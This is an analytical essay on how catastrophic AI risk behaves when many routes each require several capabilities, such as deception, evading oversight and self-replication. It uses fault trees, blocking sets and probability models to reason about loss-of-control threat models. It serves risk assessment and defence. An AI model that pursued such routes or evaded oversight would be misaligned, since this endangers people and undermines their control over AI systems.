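# Many Routes to AI Catastrophe, Each Requiring Several Capabilities: How Overall Risk Behaves

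## What does it mean to have many routes that each need several capabilities?

Research on catastrophic AI risk concerns the chance that AI systems cause, or help people cause, harm on the scale of mass deaths or a lasting loss of human control. Much of it starts from lists of capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by a large international group of experts, lists seven that bear on loss of control: acting autonomously on plans, deception, inferring what people believe and want, awareness of its own situation, evading oversight, persuasion, and making copies of itself. To cause loss of control, a system would need a range of such abilities, but experts do not agree on which combination, or at what level. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 empirical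 studies on eight similar properties. They assessed each property separately, and they list the lack of a model of how the properties work together as a limitation.

A route to catastrophe may require several capabilities at once, so a system that lacks any one of them can't follow it. But there may be many routes, and they need not all require the same capabilities. A system with a serious weakness might therefore be harmless along most routes but dangerous along one where the weakness doesn't matter.

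### Routes, requirements and menus

A *route* is one way to catastrophe. Its *requirements are the capabilities* it cannot do without, each at or above a stated level, and the route is open only if the AI system meets all of them. The *menu of routes* is the set of alternatives, any one of which is enough for catastrophe. In logic, each route is *conjunctive* because it needs all of its requirements, and the menu is *disjunctive* because catastrophe needs only one of its routes.

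Take five capabilities and three routes. Let A be breaking into computer networks, B operating for weeks without human help, C knowledge of dangerous pathogens, D guiding a person through laboratory work, and E persuading people. Catastrophe is possible if

(A and B) or (C and D) or (A and E)

is satisfied. The labels only make the letters easier to remember, and a realistic route would need more than two things. A is a *shared requirement*, one that appears in several or all of the routes.

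Arguments about AI risk often include only half of this structure, either the alternative routes or the need for several conditions at once. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives an example of each. Joseph Carlsmith models existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI as requiring six conditions to hold together. Nate Soares models the risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a set of conditions, any one of which could cause disaster. The entry treats both models as simplifications, since disaster might follow if two conditions hold together or if some other condition holds alone. Kaj Sotala's scenarios and Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum's fault tree for AI catastrophe include both halves.

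Epidemiologists call the same structure causal pies. Each pie is a set of factors that together suffice for a disease, and a person can fall ill through any complete pie. As *Assessing causality in epidemiology* explains, the tuberculosis bacterium is part of every pie for tuberculosis but never a whole pie by itself. It is a requirement that all the routes share, so removing it would block them all. Marketing researchers call the structure "disjunctions of conjunctions", which Ding, Gaskin and Hauser (2009) include among the rules shoppers use to decide which products to consider.

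A system's *capability profile* is its level on each of the relevant capabilities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes profiles of this kind over ten cognitive faculties, scored against a sample of people. For example, a system might score above the human median on most faculties and below it on a few. A profile is *uneven* when some levels are far higher than others. AI researchers often call such profiles "jagged", and they disagree about whether jaggedness makes catastrophe less likely.

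The definitions fit into one line of mathematics. Write x(j) for the system's level on capability j, and t(r, j) for the level of j that route r needs. Route r is open when every margin x(j) − t(r, j) is zero or more, which is to say when the smallest margin is. Some route on the menu is open when

max over routes r of [ min over requirements j of r of ( x(j) − t(r, j) ) ] ≥ 0.

The thresholds have the label r because two routes can need the same capability at different levels. Suppose A is skill at breaking into networks. If (A and B) needs an expert's skill and (A and E) needs only a competent amateur's, a system with skill between those levels meets the A requirement for (A and E) but not for (A and B). The letters in the example don't show this difference, and it is simplest to assume that both routes need A at the same level.

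### Three ways to combine strengths and weaknesses

The inner part of that formula is a *weakest-link rule*, which means the capability that is lowest relative to what the route needs decides the outcome. Two other rules are common in thinking about AI. A *compensatory rule* allows more of one capability to make up for less of another, as an average does. An *any-one rule* requires only one capability to be high enough. The table applies all three rules to a task that draws on capabilities A and B, each scored from 0 to 10, with 6 as the danger mark.

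| Profile | A | B | Weakest link (lowest score at least 6) | Compensatory (average at least 6) | Any one strength (highest score at least 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 6 | 6 | Dangerous | Dangerous | Dangerous |
| Lopsided | 9 | 4 | Not dangerous | Dangerous (6.5) | Dangerous |
| Very lopsided | 9 | 1 | Not dangerous | Not dangerous (5) | Dangerous |

A system's average score can never be below its lowest score or above its highest, so the weakest-link rule always gives the shortest list of dangerous systems. The rules give different results only for systems with uneven capabilities, so the choice of rule would hardly matter if AI systems had roughly equal levels on everything.

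Economists have long used these rules. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished public goods by whether their total supply is the sum of people's contributions, the smallest contribution, or the largest. *System Reliability and Free Riding*, by Varian, illustrates the three cases with city walls. A single wall may be as strong as the builders' combined effort or only as good as its lowest point, and if a city has several walls, only the highest may matter. Varian adds that many systems mix these cases. A set of routes is such a mixture, with a weakest-link rule inside each route and a best-shot rule across them.

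Between the average and the minimum lies a whole range of intermediate rules. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, combines n capability scores s(1) to s(n) with the generalized mean,

M(p) = [ (s(1)^p + … + s(n)^p) / n ]^(1/p),

in which the exponent p sets how far strengths can offset weaknesses. At p = 1 it is the ordinary average. As p falls through 0 (the geometric mean) and −1 (the harmonic mean), low scores weigh more and more, and as p goes to minus infinity only the minimum counts. (Letting p go to plus infinity gives the maximum, the any-one rule.) Fourati applied this to published scores for two OpenAI models on ten cognitive domains. GPT-4 averaged 27% and GPT-5 averaged 58%. The geometric means were 0 and 16, and both harmonic means were 0, because each model had at least one domain at or near zero. These scores measure generality and not danger, but they show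 how much of a verdict on an uneven system can come from the rule and how little from the data.

Test theorists make a similar distinction about exam questions that need several skills. *Misspecifying non-compensatory as compensatory IRT* (2025) compares two kinds of model. The compensatory model adds a learner's skills together before computing the chance of a right answer. The non-compensatory model multiplies a separate probability for each skill, so no skill can substitute for another.

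The word "compensatory" has two conflicting uses, though. *On the Identifiability of Diagnostic Classification Models* (2017) applies it to a model in which having any one of the listed skills is enough. Marketing Dictionary's *Choice Criteria* calls the "any one will do" rule *non*compensatory, because good and bad points never balance each other out. The first usage concerns whether having X can replace lacking Y, and the second concerns whether small gains in X can offset small losses in Y. Any one of several routes is enough for catastrophe, so a set of routes could be compensatory in the first sense without behaving anything like an average.

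### AND gates, OR gates and blocking sets

Engineers have used fault trees to describe this structure since the early 1960s. A fault tree breaks an unwanted "top event" down into its causes, and then breaks those down into their own causes. An *AND gate* passes a failure upward only if all of its inputs occur, and an *OR gate* does so if at least one occurs. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) uses the example of the "fish doorbell" in Utrecht, where a lock should open for migrating fish when either the public, watching an underwater camera online, or the lock operator notices them. The lock fails to open if the electricity fails, or if the public and the operator both fail to notice the fish. A *cut set* is any set of basic failures that together cause the top event, and it is minimal if no smaller part of it would do so. The doorbell has two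 minimal cut sets: the electricity failing, and the public and the operator both failing.

Attack trees apply the same logic to an adversary. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) uses the example of opening a safe, where the branches include picking the lock, cutting the safe open and learning the combination. Learning the combination by eavesdropping requires both listening in on the owner and getting the owner to say the numbers aloud. Schneier marks each basic step as possible or impossible and works upward. An AND node is possible only if all its children are, and an OR node is possible if any child is. In his example, the only two possible attacks are cutting the safe open and bribing the owner. Similarly, an AI system's capability profile determines which basic steps the system can perform.

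The tree for the three-route example has one OR gate at the top and three AND gates beneath it. Catastrophe is the top event, and the minimal cut sets are the three routes: {A, B}, {C, D} and {A, E}.

A *blocking set* is the reverse, a set of capabilities whose absence closes every route. It has to contain at least one requirement from each. Suppose the system lacks A. Then (A and B) and (A and E) are both closed, and only (C and D) remains, so lacking either C or D finishes the job. If the system does have A, it must lack both B and E, and again either C or D. That gives four minimal blocking sets:

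- {A, C}
- {A, D}
- {B, C, E}
- {B, D, E}

No capability appears in all three routes, so weakness in any one capability isn't enough to make this system safe. The shared requirement, A, still helps, because the blocking sets that contain A are smaller than those that don't. If the third route had been (D and E), every blocking set would still have needed at least two members, but lacking A would have closed only one route.

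Nicoletti, Hahn and Stoelinga (2022), in *BFL*, work through a smaller tree of this shape for COVID-19 on a building site. The virus is present if an infected worker joins the team and nobody detects it, or if the team uses an infected object and disinfection fails. The tree has two minimal cut sets, and four minimal sets of safeguards that suffice, one for each way of picking one item from each pair. Nicoletti and colleagues call these sets of safeguards minimal *path sets*, the standard term when the top event is the failure. If we instead treat the attack as the system, so that it "works" when catastrophe happens, the two names swap and the sets of safeguards are called cut sets. *Structure functions and minimal path sets* (2014) notes this swap in its discussion of dual systems.

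Using the trees requires two assumptions. The first is that more capability never closes a route, just as further breakdowns never mend a failed machine. This is not always true. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding AI hazards that looks for dangers from incompetence as well as from competence, and a system that causes an accident through poor judgement might stop doing so as it improves. The second assumption is that the tree is complete. Jackson and colleagues point out that nuclear and aerospace engineers can usually specify in advance how a plant or an aircraft might fail, but that there is no such assurance for general-purpose AI in open-ended settings. A blocking set closes every route in the tree, but it may not close a route that nobody has thought of.

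### Getting round a weakness

An AI system that falls short on one of a route's requirements might substitute something else within that route, switch to another route, or fix the shortfall.

Substitution means using a strong capability to do the work of a weak one. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) calls such workarounds "capability contortions" and gives the example of retrieval-augmented generation, in which looking things up in an external store masks a model's poor memory. Under the strict definition of a requirement, a successful substitution shows that someone described the route incorrectly. If a search tool can replace memory, memory was never required, and the route should be listed as two routes, one with memory and one with search. The apparent amount of substitution therefore depends partly on how finely people describe the requirements.

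Fixing a weakness changes a system's capability profile. Developers may train the weakness away, or users may supply the missing ability through a tool, a second model or a human accomplice. For this reason, Jackson and colleagues assess the whole system, including its tools and interfaces, rather than the model alone. Fourati simulated a fix by raising GPT-5's score for long-term memory storage from 0 to 30 and leaving its nine other scores unchanged, which raised the stricter measures substantially.

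*Route switching* leaves both the profile and the requirements unchanged. A system without B cannot complete (A and B), but if it has C and D, it can complete (C and D) instead. Its lack of B then no longer matters, although the first route remains closed. Whether a menu of routes can offset weaknesses in this way depends on its structure, and the question would arise even if substitution never worked and nobody repaired anything.

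### An open route is only a possibility

Knowing the routes and the capabilities they require is not enough to give the probability of a catastrophe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three factors that loss of control would need: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives access and opportunity. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise separates capabilities that undermine control from how often, and why, systems use them. The propensity can also come from a person who directs the AI system to do harm. Schneier makes a similar point about burglars and spies, whose skill, money, access and appetite for risk determine which branches of the attack tree a defender has to worry about.

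Suppose a route is certainly open, there is a 10% chance that someone attempts it in a given year, and defences stop nine attempts in ten. The risk along that route is then 1% a year. If nobody attempts it, the risk falls to zero, even though the route is still open. Better defences can also raise the level of skill that a route needs and so close it to some systems. But the logic of routes bears directly only on whether a system could cause a catastrophe, not on how likely one is.

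By definition, a strength cannot offset a weakness within a single route. A system without enough of B cannot open (A and B), however good it gets at A. The definition of a menu does not rule out offsetting, so a strength might still offset a weakness across the menu as a whole.

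## When does a menu of strict routes let strengths offset weaknesses?

A strength offsets a weakness if a system that gets worse at one thing can stay just as dangerous by getting better at another. Whether a menu allows this depends on where its thresholds lie. With only two capabilities, we can see this on a graph.

### The staircase

If the two capabilities are A and B, each scored from 0 upward with no fixed maximum, a route can be written as a pair of thresholds. Route (5, 5), for example, requires at least 5 on both. On a graph with A on the horizontal axis and B on the vertical axis, the systems that can follow this route fill the area above and to the right of (5, 5), a danger region with an L-shaped edge. Systems at (5, 4.9) and (50, 4.9) are both outside it because they score below 5 on B.

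A second route adds another region of the same shape. Together the two regions form the danger region, whose edge is a staircase. The diagram shows the staircase for five routes: (9, 1), (7, 3), (5, 5), (3, 7) and (1, 9). An X marks a dangerous profile and a dot marks a safe one.

```
 B
10 | . X X X X X X X X X X
 9 | . X X X X X X X X X X
 8 | . . . X X X X X X X X
 7 | . . . X X X X X X X X
 6 | . . . . . X X X X X X
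 5 | . . . . . X X X X X X
 4 | . . . . . . . X X X X
 3 | . . . . . . . X X X X
 2 | . . . . . . . . . X X
 1 | . . . . . . . . . X X
 0 | . . . . . . . . . . .
     0 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 9 10  A
```

The two thresholds of each route add up to 10, so a profile that totals less than 10 can't meet both thresholds of any route and is always safe. A profile that totals 12 or more, with at least 1 on each capability, is always dangerous. If its level on A is at least 7 but below 9, its level on B must be above 3, which opens (7, 3). The same argument works on each of the other steps, and a level of 9 or more on A opens (9, 1) because the level on B is at least 1. Between 10 and 12, whether a profile is dangerous depends on how the total is split between A and B. For example, (7, 3) is dangerous, but (8.9, 2.9) is safe although it totals 11.8.

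So five strict routes come close to a rule on the sum of A and B. A system that drops from 5 to 3 on B remains dangerous if it rises from 5 to 7 on A. Adding routes brings the menu closer to that rule. With nine routes, spaced one point apart from (9, 1) to (1, 9), the uncertain band covers only totals between 10 and 11. With seventeen routes, spaced half a point apart, the band is half a point wide.

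This resemblance fails when either capability is below 1, however, because all five routes require at least 1 on each. A system at (20, 0.9) is therefore safe. A could make up for a complete lack of B only if the menu included a route such as (10, 0), which requires no B.

### Where the thresholds lie

The number of routes is a poor guide to how much offsetting a menu allows. For example, a menu could instead have the five routes (5.2, 4.8), (5.1, 4.9), (5, 5), (4.9, 5.1) and (4.8, 5.2), each with thresholds that also total 10. Under this menu, a system with less than 4.8 on either capability is safe, however strong it is on the other, and a system with at least 5.2 on both is always dangerous. This is almost the same as the weakest-link rule, and adding a thousand more routes in the same small area would not change that.

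Now suppose the only routes are (9, 1) and (1, 9). The profile (8, 8) is safe and (9, 1) is dangerous. No average or weakest-link rule could produce both results, since (8, 8) has the higher average and the higher minimum. This menu is closer to the any-one rule, because a system needs to be outstanding at one thing and barely competent at the other.

| Profile (A, B) | Five routes, spread out | Five routes, close to (5, 5) | Only (9, 1) and (1, 9) |
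|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 1) | Dangerous | Safe | Dangerous |
| (7, 3) | Dangerous | Safe | Safe |
| (10, 4) | Dangerous | Safe | Dangerous |
| (8, 2) | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| (8, 8) | Dangerous | Dangerous | Safe |

How much strengths can offset weaknesses depends on how far apart the routes' thresholds are. Each capability has a lowest and a highest threshold across the menu. If a capability is below its lowest threshold, every route is closed, however strong the other capabilities are. Raising it past its highest threshold opens no new routes. Offsetting can happen only between these two levels, which are 1 and 9 in the spread-out menu and 4.8 and 5.2 in the clustered one.

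A route adds nothing to the menu if any system that meets it already meets an easier one. For example, adding (6, 6) makes no difference if (5, 5) is already there. In *Monotonic Optimization in Communication and Networking Systems*, Zhang, Qian and Huang (2013) study staircases of this kind as a tool for engineering problems, and they delete such redundant corners because doing so doesn't change the shape. Comparing the requirements of a long list of scenarios could therefore reduce it to a few routes.

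### Capabilities that a system has or lacks

The same thing happens if each capability is simply present or absent. Take the menu

(A and B) or (A and C) or (B and C).

Each route is strict, but the menu as a whole requires only any two of the three capabilities, so any capability can substitute for any other. For example, a system that has A and B is just as dangerous if it loses B and gains C.

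An "any k of n" rule is a menu with one route for each way of choosing k capabilities from n. *Sequential testing problem* (2025), a review of work on how to test complex systems efficiently, describes such rules as points systems in which each working component earns one point and the system works if it earns at least k. Every component is necessary when k equals n, and any one component is enough when k is 1.

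The number of routes grows quickly in between. "Any two of three" takes three routes, and "any five of ten" takes 252, the most that a menu on ten yes-or-no capabilities can have without redundant routes. This maximum follows from Sperner's theorem. *Counting inequivalent monotone Boolean functions* (2012) explains that the theorem limits how many sets can be drawn from n items if no set contains another.

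Capabilities can also count for different amounts. Under (A and B) or (A and C), for example, A could earn two points and B and C one point each, with danger starting at three points. B and C can then replace each other, but nothing can replace A. Decision analysts have studied these structures. *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* (Ersek Uyanık, 2023) examines a model that classes an option as good, rather than bad, if it does well on some "sufficient coalition" of criteria. A sufficient coalition corresponds to the requirements of an open route. Weights and a threshold can reproduce some lists of coalitions, but the model also allows lists that they can't reproduce.

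No points system can reproduce the three-route example introduced earlier, (A and B) or (C and D) or (A and E). Suppose one could, with points a, b, c, d and e for the five capabilities and a danger mark of t. Routes (A and B) and (C and D) are each enough, so a + b ≥ t and c + d ≥ t. Adding these gives a + b + c + d ≥ 2t. But a system with only A and C can't complete any route, and neither can one with only B and D, so a + c < t and b + d < t. Adding these gives a + b + c + d < 2t, which is a contradiction.

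The value of C in this menu depends on whether the system also has D, so C has no fixed value to add to a total. A menu can allow a good deal of offsetting without behaving like an average, even a weighted one.

Ersek Uyanık gives the number of possible menus, known as a Dedekind number, as 168 for four yes-or-no criteria and more than 2.4 trillion for seven. These counts include the trivial cases in which every option passes or none does. A weakest-link rule over all seven criteria and an "any four of seven" rule are both among the 2.4 trillion, and knowing that every route is strict doesn't rule out any of them.

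### Any rule can be a menu

A menu of strict routes can reproduce *any* rule under which more capability never reduces danger. For each profile that the rule classes as dangerous, the menu includes a route whose thresholds are that profile's own capability levels.

- Every profile that the rule classes as dangerous opens a route on this menu, namely the one made from its own levels.
- Every profile that opens a route is dangerous under the rule. If y opens the route made from x, then y is at least as high as x on every capability. Since x is dangerous and more capability never reduces danger, y is dangerous too.

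So the menu and the rule agree about every profile.

Most of these routes are redundant. If levels come in whole numbers, the only routes needed come from minimal dangerous profiles, which would become safe if any one level fell by a point. For yes-or-no capabilities, *Combinatorial and Algorithmic Properties of One Matrix Structure at Monotone Boolean Functions* (2019) notes that this trimmed list is unique. If levels vary continuously, matching a rule exactly may require infinitely many routes, but Zhang and colleagues explain that a staircase made from finitely many routes can approximate the rule as closely as desired.

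*Axiomatization of utility, outranking and decision rule preference models for multiple-criteria classification* (Slowinski, Greco and Matarazzo, 2002) gives a version of the theorem for sorting options into any number of ordered classes. Sorting by a score that never falls when an option improves on some criterion, with cut-offs between the classes, is equivalent to sorting by a set of rules of the form "if this criterion is at least this high and that one is at least that high, then the option belongs in this class or a higher one".

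The theorem covers all three rules the introduction compared for combining strengths and weaknesses, each with a danger mark of 6. The weakest-link rule is a menu with one route, (6, 6). The any-one rule has two routes, (6, 0) and (0, 6). For whole-number scores up to 10, the average rule has nine routes, which run from (10, 2) through (6, 6) to (2, 10). Under the average rule, the profile (9, 4) is dangerous because it opens the route (9, 3), but (9, 1) is not dangerous because it opens no route.

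*A theoretical look at Electre Tri-nB and related sorting models* (Bouyssou, Marchant and Pirlot, 2020) gives a more complicated example, in which a method judges whether an option is acceptable from its scores on three criteria. The method compares the option with two reference profiles, gives partial credit for near misses, adds up the credits using weights, and penalises very low scores, sometimes enough to veto the option. In this example, the procedure is equivalent to a list of twelve minimal profiles, including (7, 6, 2), (7, 4, 4) and (2, 5, 7). An option is acceptable if it equals or beats at least one of the twelve on every criterion.

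Those twelve profiles are routes if "acceptable" is replaced by "dangerous". The list roughly resembles a rule on the sum, since the profiles' totals all lie between 14 and 16, but every profile also needs at least 3 on the middle criterion. An option at (10, 2.5, 10) therefore fails despite its total of 22.5.

The theorem shows that strict routes, each of which needs all of its requirements, are compatible with a weakest-link rule for overall risk, an average, and everything in between. So knowing that every route to catastrophe is strict doesn't establish that overall risk follows the weakest link, or that it is compensatory. The proof constructs its routes from a rule that somebody has already chosen. Whether those routes exist in the world, and how likely any of them is to be open, are empirical questions.

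The menu may also have to be extremely long. Suppose there are ten capabilities, scored in whole numbers from 0 to 10, and a system is dangerous if its total is at least 50. Copying this rule exactly takes about a billion routes, one for every way of reaching exactly 50. An approximation needs fewer, but the uncertain band widens as the number of capabilities grows. Suppose there is a route for every whole-number combination of thresholds that adds up to the required total, but systems' levels can fall between whole numbers. The band is then one point wide for two capabilities and nine points wide for ten. Anyone who says that a menu closely resembles an average across many capabilities is therefore making a strong claim about how many routes exist and how evenly they are spread.

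### Degrees of danger

So far a profile has been either dangerous or safe. A similar result holds for rules that give a degree of danger, f(x), provided that they meet two conditions: f never falls when a capability rises, and it scales proportionally, so that doubling every capability doubles f. Then

f(x) = max over profiles y of [ f(y) × min over capabilities i of ( x(i) / y(i) ) ].

(The minimum skips any capability for which y(i) is zero.)

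Each profile y works as a recipe with fixed proportions, and the minimum is how many batches the system can make. If the recipe is (2, 1), a system at (8, 3) has enough A for four batches but enough B for only three. The extra A adds nothing, as on any strict route. The system's overall danger is the most that any one recipe gives.

For any recipe y, let m be the smallest ratio of x to y across the capabilities. Then x is at least m × y on every capability, so f(x) is at least f(m × y), which equals m × f(y) because f scales proportionally. Therefore no recipe can give more than f(x). The recipe y = x gives exactly f(x), because every ratio is 1.

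For example, let f be the ordinary average and take a system at (8, 4), which averages 6. Recipe (5, 5) has an average of 5, and the system has enough for only 0.8 of a batch, which gives 4. Recipe (2, 1) has an average of 1.5, and the system has enough for four batches, which gives 6. The system's average equals the best result across recipes, even though surplus adds nothing in any single recipe. The generalized means that Fourati used to score AI models, from the minimum to the maximum, all meet the two conditions, so strict recipes can produce every one of them.

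Rubinov and Glover (1998) study functions of this kind in *Duality for increasing positively homogeneous functions and normal sets*. In *Technological Choice Generating Normalized CES Production Functions*, Matveenko and Matveenko (2015) credit the formula to Rubinov and Glover and to earlier work by Matveenko. Economists use the formula to build production functions, including the common Cobb-Douglas form, from what Matveenko and Matveenko call a "technological menu".

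Martinez-Legaz and Rubinov (2001), in *Increasing positively homogeneous functions defined on R^n*, show that the formula can fail if levels may be negative, but starting every scale at zero easily avoids this. Proportional scaling is a stronger assumption, and there is no obvious reason why danger should scale proportionally. Without that assumption, each degree of danger needs its own menu, as in the version by Slowinski and colleagues.

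### How route switching differs from true compensation

Even a menu that closely resembles a sum works by route switching, which isn't quite the same as compensation. Suppose a system at (5, 5) under the original five-route menu loses half a point on B. Under a rule on the sum, an extra half point on A would make it dangerous again. Under the menu, A has to rise from 5 to 7 before another route opens, though that same rise would be enough even if B had fallen to 3.

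Economists find the same pattern when they study firms that can only copy one another's methods. *Maximum incremental (minimum decremental) ratio and one-sided RTS in FDH production technologies* (Mostafaee and Soleimani-damaneh, 2018) gives an example with producers that turn 3 units of input into 4 of output, 5 into 5, and 6 into 13. A producer that raises its input from 3 to 4.9 gets no extra output, but going from 5 to 6 adds 8. Output rises in steps, so at an efficient point the rate of return to a small change in input is always either zero or infinite. Similarly, if a small improvement in an AI system opens no route to catastrophe, that is weak evidence about what the next small improvement will do.

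The steps remain because routes to catastrophe don't blend. Someone who has completed half of each of two attacks hasn't carried out an attack, and a hybrid plan that works is a further route with its own thresholds. *Kolm-Pollack Form, Translation Homotheticity and Tropical Limit of Production Technologies* (2024) contrasts models of production that fill in the gaps between observed methods with models that keep the steps. A factory might split its day between two methods and so reach any point on the straight line between them. If routes to catastrophe could be mixed in this way, half of (9, 1) and half of (1, 9) would make (5, 5), and two extreme routes would be enough to produce a rule on the sum.

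Partial progress on one route may not count towards another either. *A Survey of Automatic Generation of Attack Trees and Attack Graphs* (Konsta, Spiga and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a small attack tree for taking full control of a computer. The intruder must complete either both authentication steps on one branch or all three steps on another. An intruder who completes one authentication step and two of the other three has completed more than half of the steps in the tree but does not gain control. A compensatory rule would add together the partial progress on the two branches.

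Under a definition from decision theory discussed in *Some remarks on the notion of compensation in MCDM*, a way of comparing options is noncompensatory if it depends only on which attributes favour each option, not on how much they favour it. By analogy, a menu with only one threshold for each capability is noncompensatory, even if it amounts to "any two of three", because the size of a surplus never matters. The five-route staircase has several thresholds for each capability, so a larger surplus can matter, but only if it reaches the next threshold.

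Switching routes to offset a weakness also requires particular routes to stay open. If defenders close (7, 3), a system at (8, 4) becomes safe, because it has too little A for (9, 1) and too little B for (5, 5). Its strength in A no longer makes up for its weakness in B. A system at (6, 6) has the same total of 12 but remains dangerous, because it can still use (5, 5).

The effect of closing a route depends on which other routes are on the menu. Under "any two of three", closing (B and C) leaves (A and B) and (A and C), so every remaining route requires A. Under "any five of ten", closing one of the 252 routes protects only against systems that have exactly the five capabilities it requires, because a system with those five and a sixth has five other routes.

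## How fast does risk rise as routes are added?

Here, *risk* means the chance that at least one of the routes is open. The chance of a catastrophe is lower, because someone or something must also attempt an open route and get past the defences. Closing one route reduces risk less when more other routes remain. How much less depends on how likely each route is to be open and whether routes tend to be open together.

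### Separate routes

Take n routes with k requirements each. Assume that the routes are separate, so that no capability appears in two of them, and that the system meets each requirement with probability p, independently of all the others. Then:

- A given route is open with probability p^k, because all k requirements must hold.
- It is closed with probability 1 − p^k.
- All n routes are closed with probability (1 − p^k)^n.

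The risk is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p^k)^n.

With p = 0.5 and k = 5, each route has a 1 in 32 chance of being open.

| Number of routes | 1 | 10 | 22 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 3% | 27% | 50% | 80% | 96% |

The first few routes each add about three percentage points to the overall risk. Later routes add less, because a new route makes a difference only if all the others are closed. The hundredth adds about 0.13 percentage points.

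When each route has more requirements, it takes more routes to bring the risk to one half. At p = 0.5, it takes roughly 0.69 × 2^k routes, where k is the number of requirements per route and 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2, so each extra requirement doubles the number. It takes 22 routes if each has five requirements, about 44 if each has six, and about 710 if each has ten. For other values of p, each extra requirement multiplies the number by about 1/p, which is 1.25 if p is 0.8 and ten if p is 0.1.

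On a menu with routes of different lengths, the short ones add most of the risk. At p = 0.5, a single route with two requirements is open a quarter of the time, which adds about as much risk as nine routes with five requirements each. O'Donnell (2021), a textbook on Boolean functions (rules that turn a list of yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no output), proves more generally that deleting every route with more than log₂(s/ε) requirements from a menu of s routes changes the outcome for at most a fraction ε of all possible profiles. For example, on a menu of 1,000 routes, those with 17 or more requirements together add less than one percentage point of risk, because there are at most 1,000 of them and each is open less than once in 100,000 times. This depends on p being 0.5. At p = 0.9, a route with 17 requirements is open 17% of the time.

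The formula is much more sensitive to p than to n. With 100 routes of five requirements, halving the number of routes lowers the risk from 96% to 80%, but halving p from 0.5 to 0.25 lowers it to 9%. A measure that makes every requirement half as likely to be met therefore lowers the risk more than one that closes half the routes.

### Where risk reaches one half

The table shows how high p must be for the risk to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, again with five requirements per route.

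| Number of routes | Risk of 10% | Risk of 50% | Risk of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

With one route, a system needs an 87% chance of meeting each requirement for the route to be as likely open as closed. With 100 routes, a 37% chance is enough to make it as likely as not that at least one is open. Adding routes therefore makes up for low odds on each requirement, but slowly, since each tenfold increase in the number of routes cuts the chance needed by a bit more than a third.

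Mathematicians call this kind of menu the *tribes* function. O'Donnell describes it as a voting rule that divides voters into tribes of equal size and returns "yes" if at least one tribe votes yes unanimously. Here, each tribe is a route and each voter is a requirement. *Every decision tree has an influential variable* credits the function to Ben-Or and Linial, whose 1985 paper was about collective coin tossing.

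*On K-wise Independent Distributions and Boolean Functions* (2012) looks at a menu with 2^m routes of m requirements each. When p is exactly 0.5, one route is open on average, and for large m the chance that none is open is close to 1/e, or 37%. The risk is then about 63%. As m grows, the risk tends to zero for any p below 0.5 and to certainty for any p above it. The change is already sudden at m = 20:

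| Menu | p = 0.4 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 routes of 5 requirements | 28% | 64% | 93% |
| About a million routes of 20 requirements | 1% | 63% | Almost 100% |

If many long routes exist and their requirements are independent, a moderate improvement in all the required capabilities could take a system from almost certainly safe to almost certainly dangerous.

A single capability, in contrast, rarely decides the outcome on such a menu. With 22 separate routes of five requirements each, or 110 in all, one requirement decides the outcome only if the system meets the other four on that route and the other 21 routes are all closed. The chance of this is (1/2)^4 × (31/32)^21, or about 3.2%. In a majority vote among about 110 people who each toss a fair coin, one voter decides the outcome about 8% of the time. O'Donnell calls this chance the input's *influence*, and presents a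 theorem by Kahn, Kalai and Linial that any rule on n inputs that is roughly as likely to give "yes" as "no" must have at least one input with an influence of order (log n)/n or more. The tribes function comes within a constant factor of that limit, so a menu of many separate routes is about as insensitive to any one requirement as such a rule can be.

The risk can change suddenly even though each requirement has only a tiny influence on it, because the influences add up. Raising p from 0.50 to 0.51 adds about 0.03 of a percentage point to the risk if it is done for one of the 110 requirements, and about 3.5 points if it is done for all of them.

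*Influential coalitions for Boolean Functions* (2014) notes that in the tribes function, a small group of inputs can have a large influence towards "yes", while only a far larger group can have a large influence towards "no". In the 22-route example, the five capabilities that make up any one route are enough to open it, but closing every route takes at least 22 missing capabilities, one from each. A system known to lack ten capabilities, each from a different route, would still have a 32% chance of an open route.

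### When requirements stand or fall together

All these numbers are based on an assumption of independence. Jackson and colleagues observe that most current models of AI risk make this assumption and that it is rarely justified, since an AI that is good at creating malware is probably also good at helping that malware avoid detection.

Suppose instead that the requirements are perfectly correlated, so that the system meets all of them with probability 0.5 and otherwise meets none. The risk is then 50% however many routes there are. With independent requirements, the risk was 3% for one route and 96% for 100. In this example, therefore, perfect correlation raises the risk for 21 or fewer routes and lowers it for 22 or more.

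Correlation among a route's requirements raises overall risk because the requirements are more likely to hold at the same time, so the route is open more often. But correlation between routes lowers overall risk because the routes are more likely to be closed at the same time, so extra routes add less. The table shows the two effects separately, with every requirement's probability fixed at 0.5.

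| Which requirements stand or fall together | 1 route | 10 routes | 100 routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 27% | 96% |
| The five within each route | 50% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| Matching requirements in different routes | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| All of them | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the third row, the first requirement is met either in every route or in none, and the same is true of the second and each later requirement. The routes are therefore all open or all closed, so 100 routes are no riskier than one. With ten routes, the risk ranges from 3% to 99.9% depending only on which requirements are correlated with each other. Knowing that an AI system's capabilities are correlated is therefore not enough to tell whether the correlation makes the system more dangerous.

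Esary, Proschan and Walkup (1966), in *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application*, proved the inequalities behind both effects. They call a set of variables *associated* if any two quantities that never fall when one of the variables rises have a covariance of zero or more. Independent variables qualify, and so do variables that all rise and fall together. For associated yes-or-no variables:

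- The chance that all of them are "yes" is at least the product of their separate chances of "yes".
- The chance that all of them are "no" is at least the product of their separate chances of "no".

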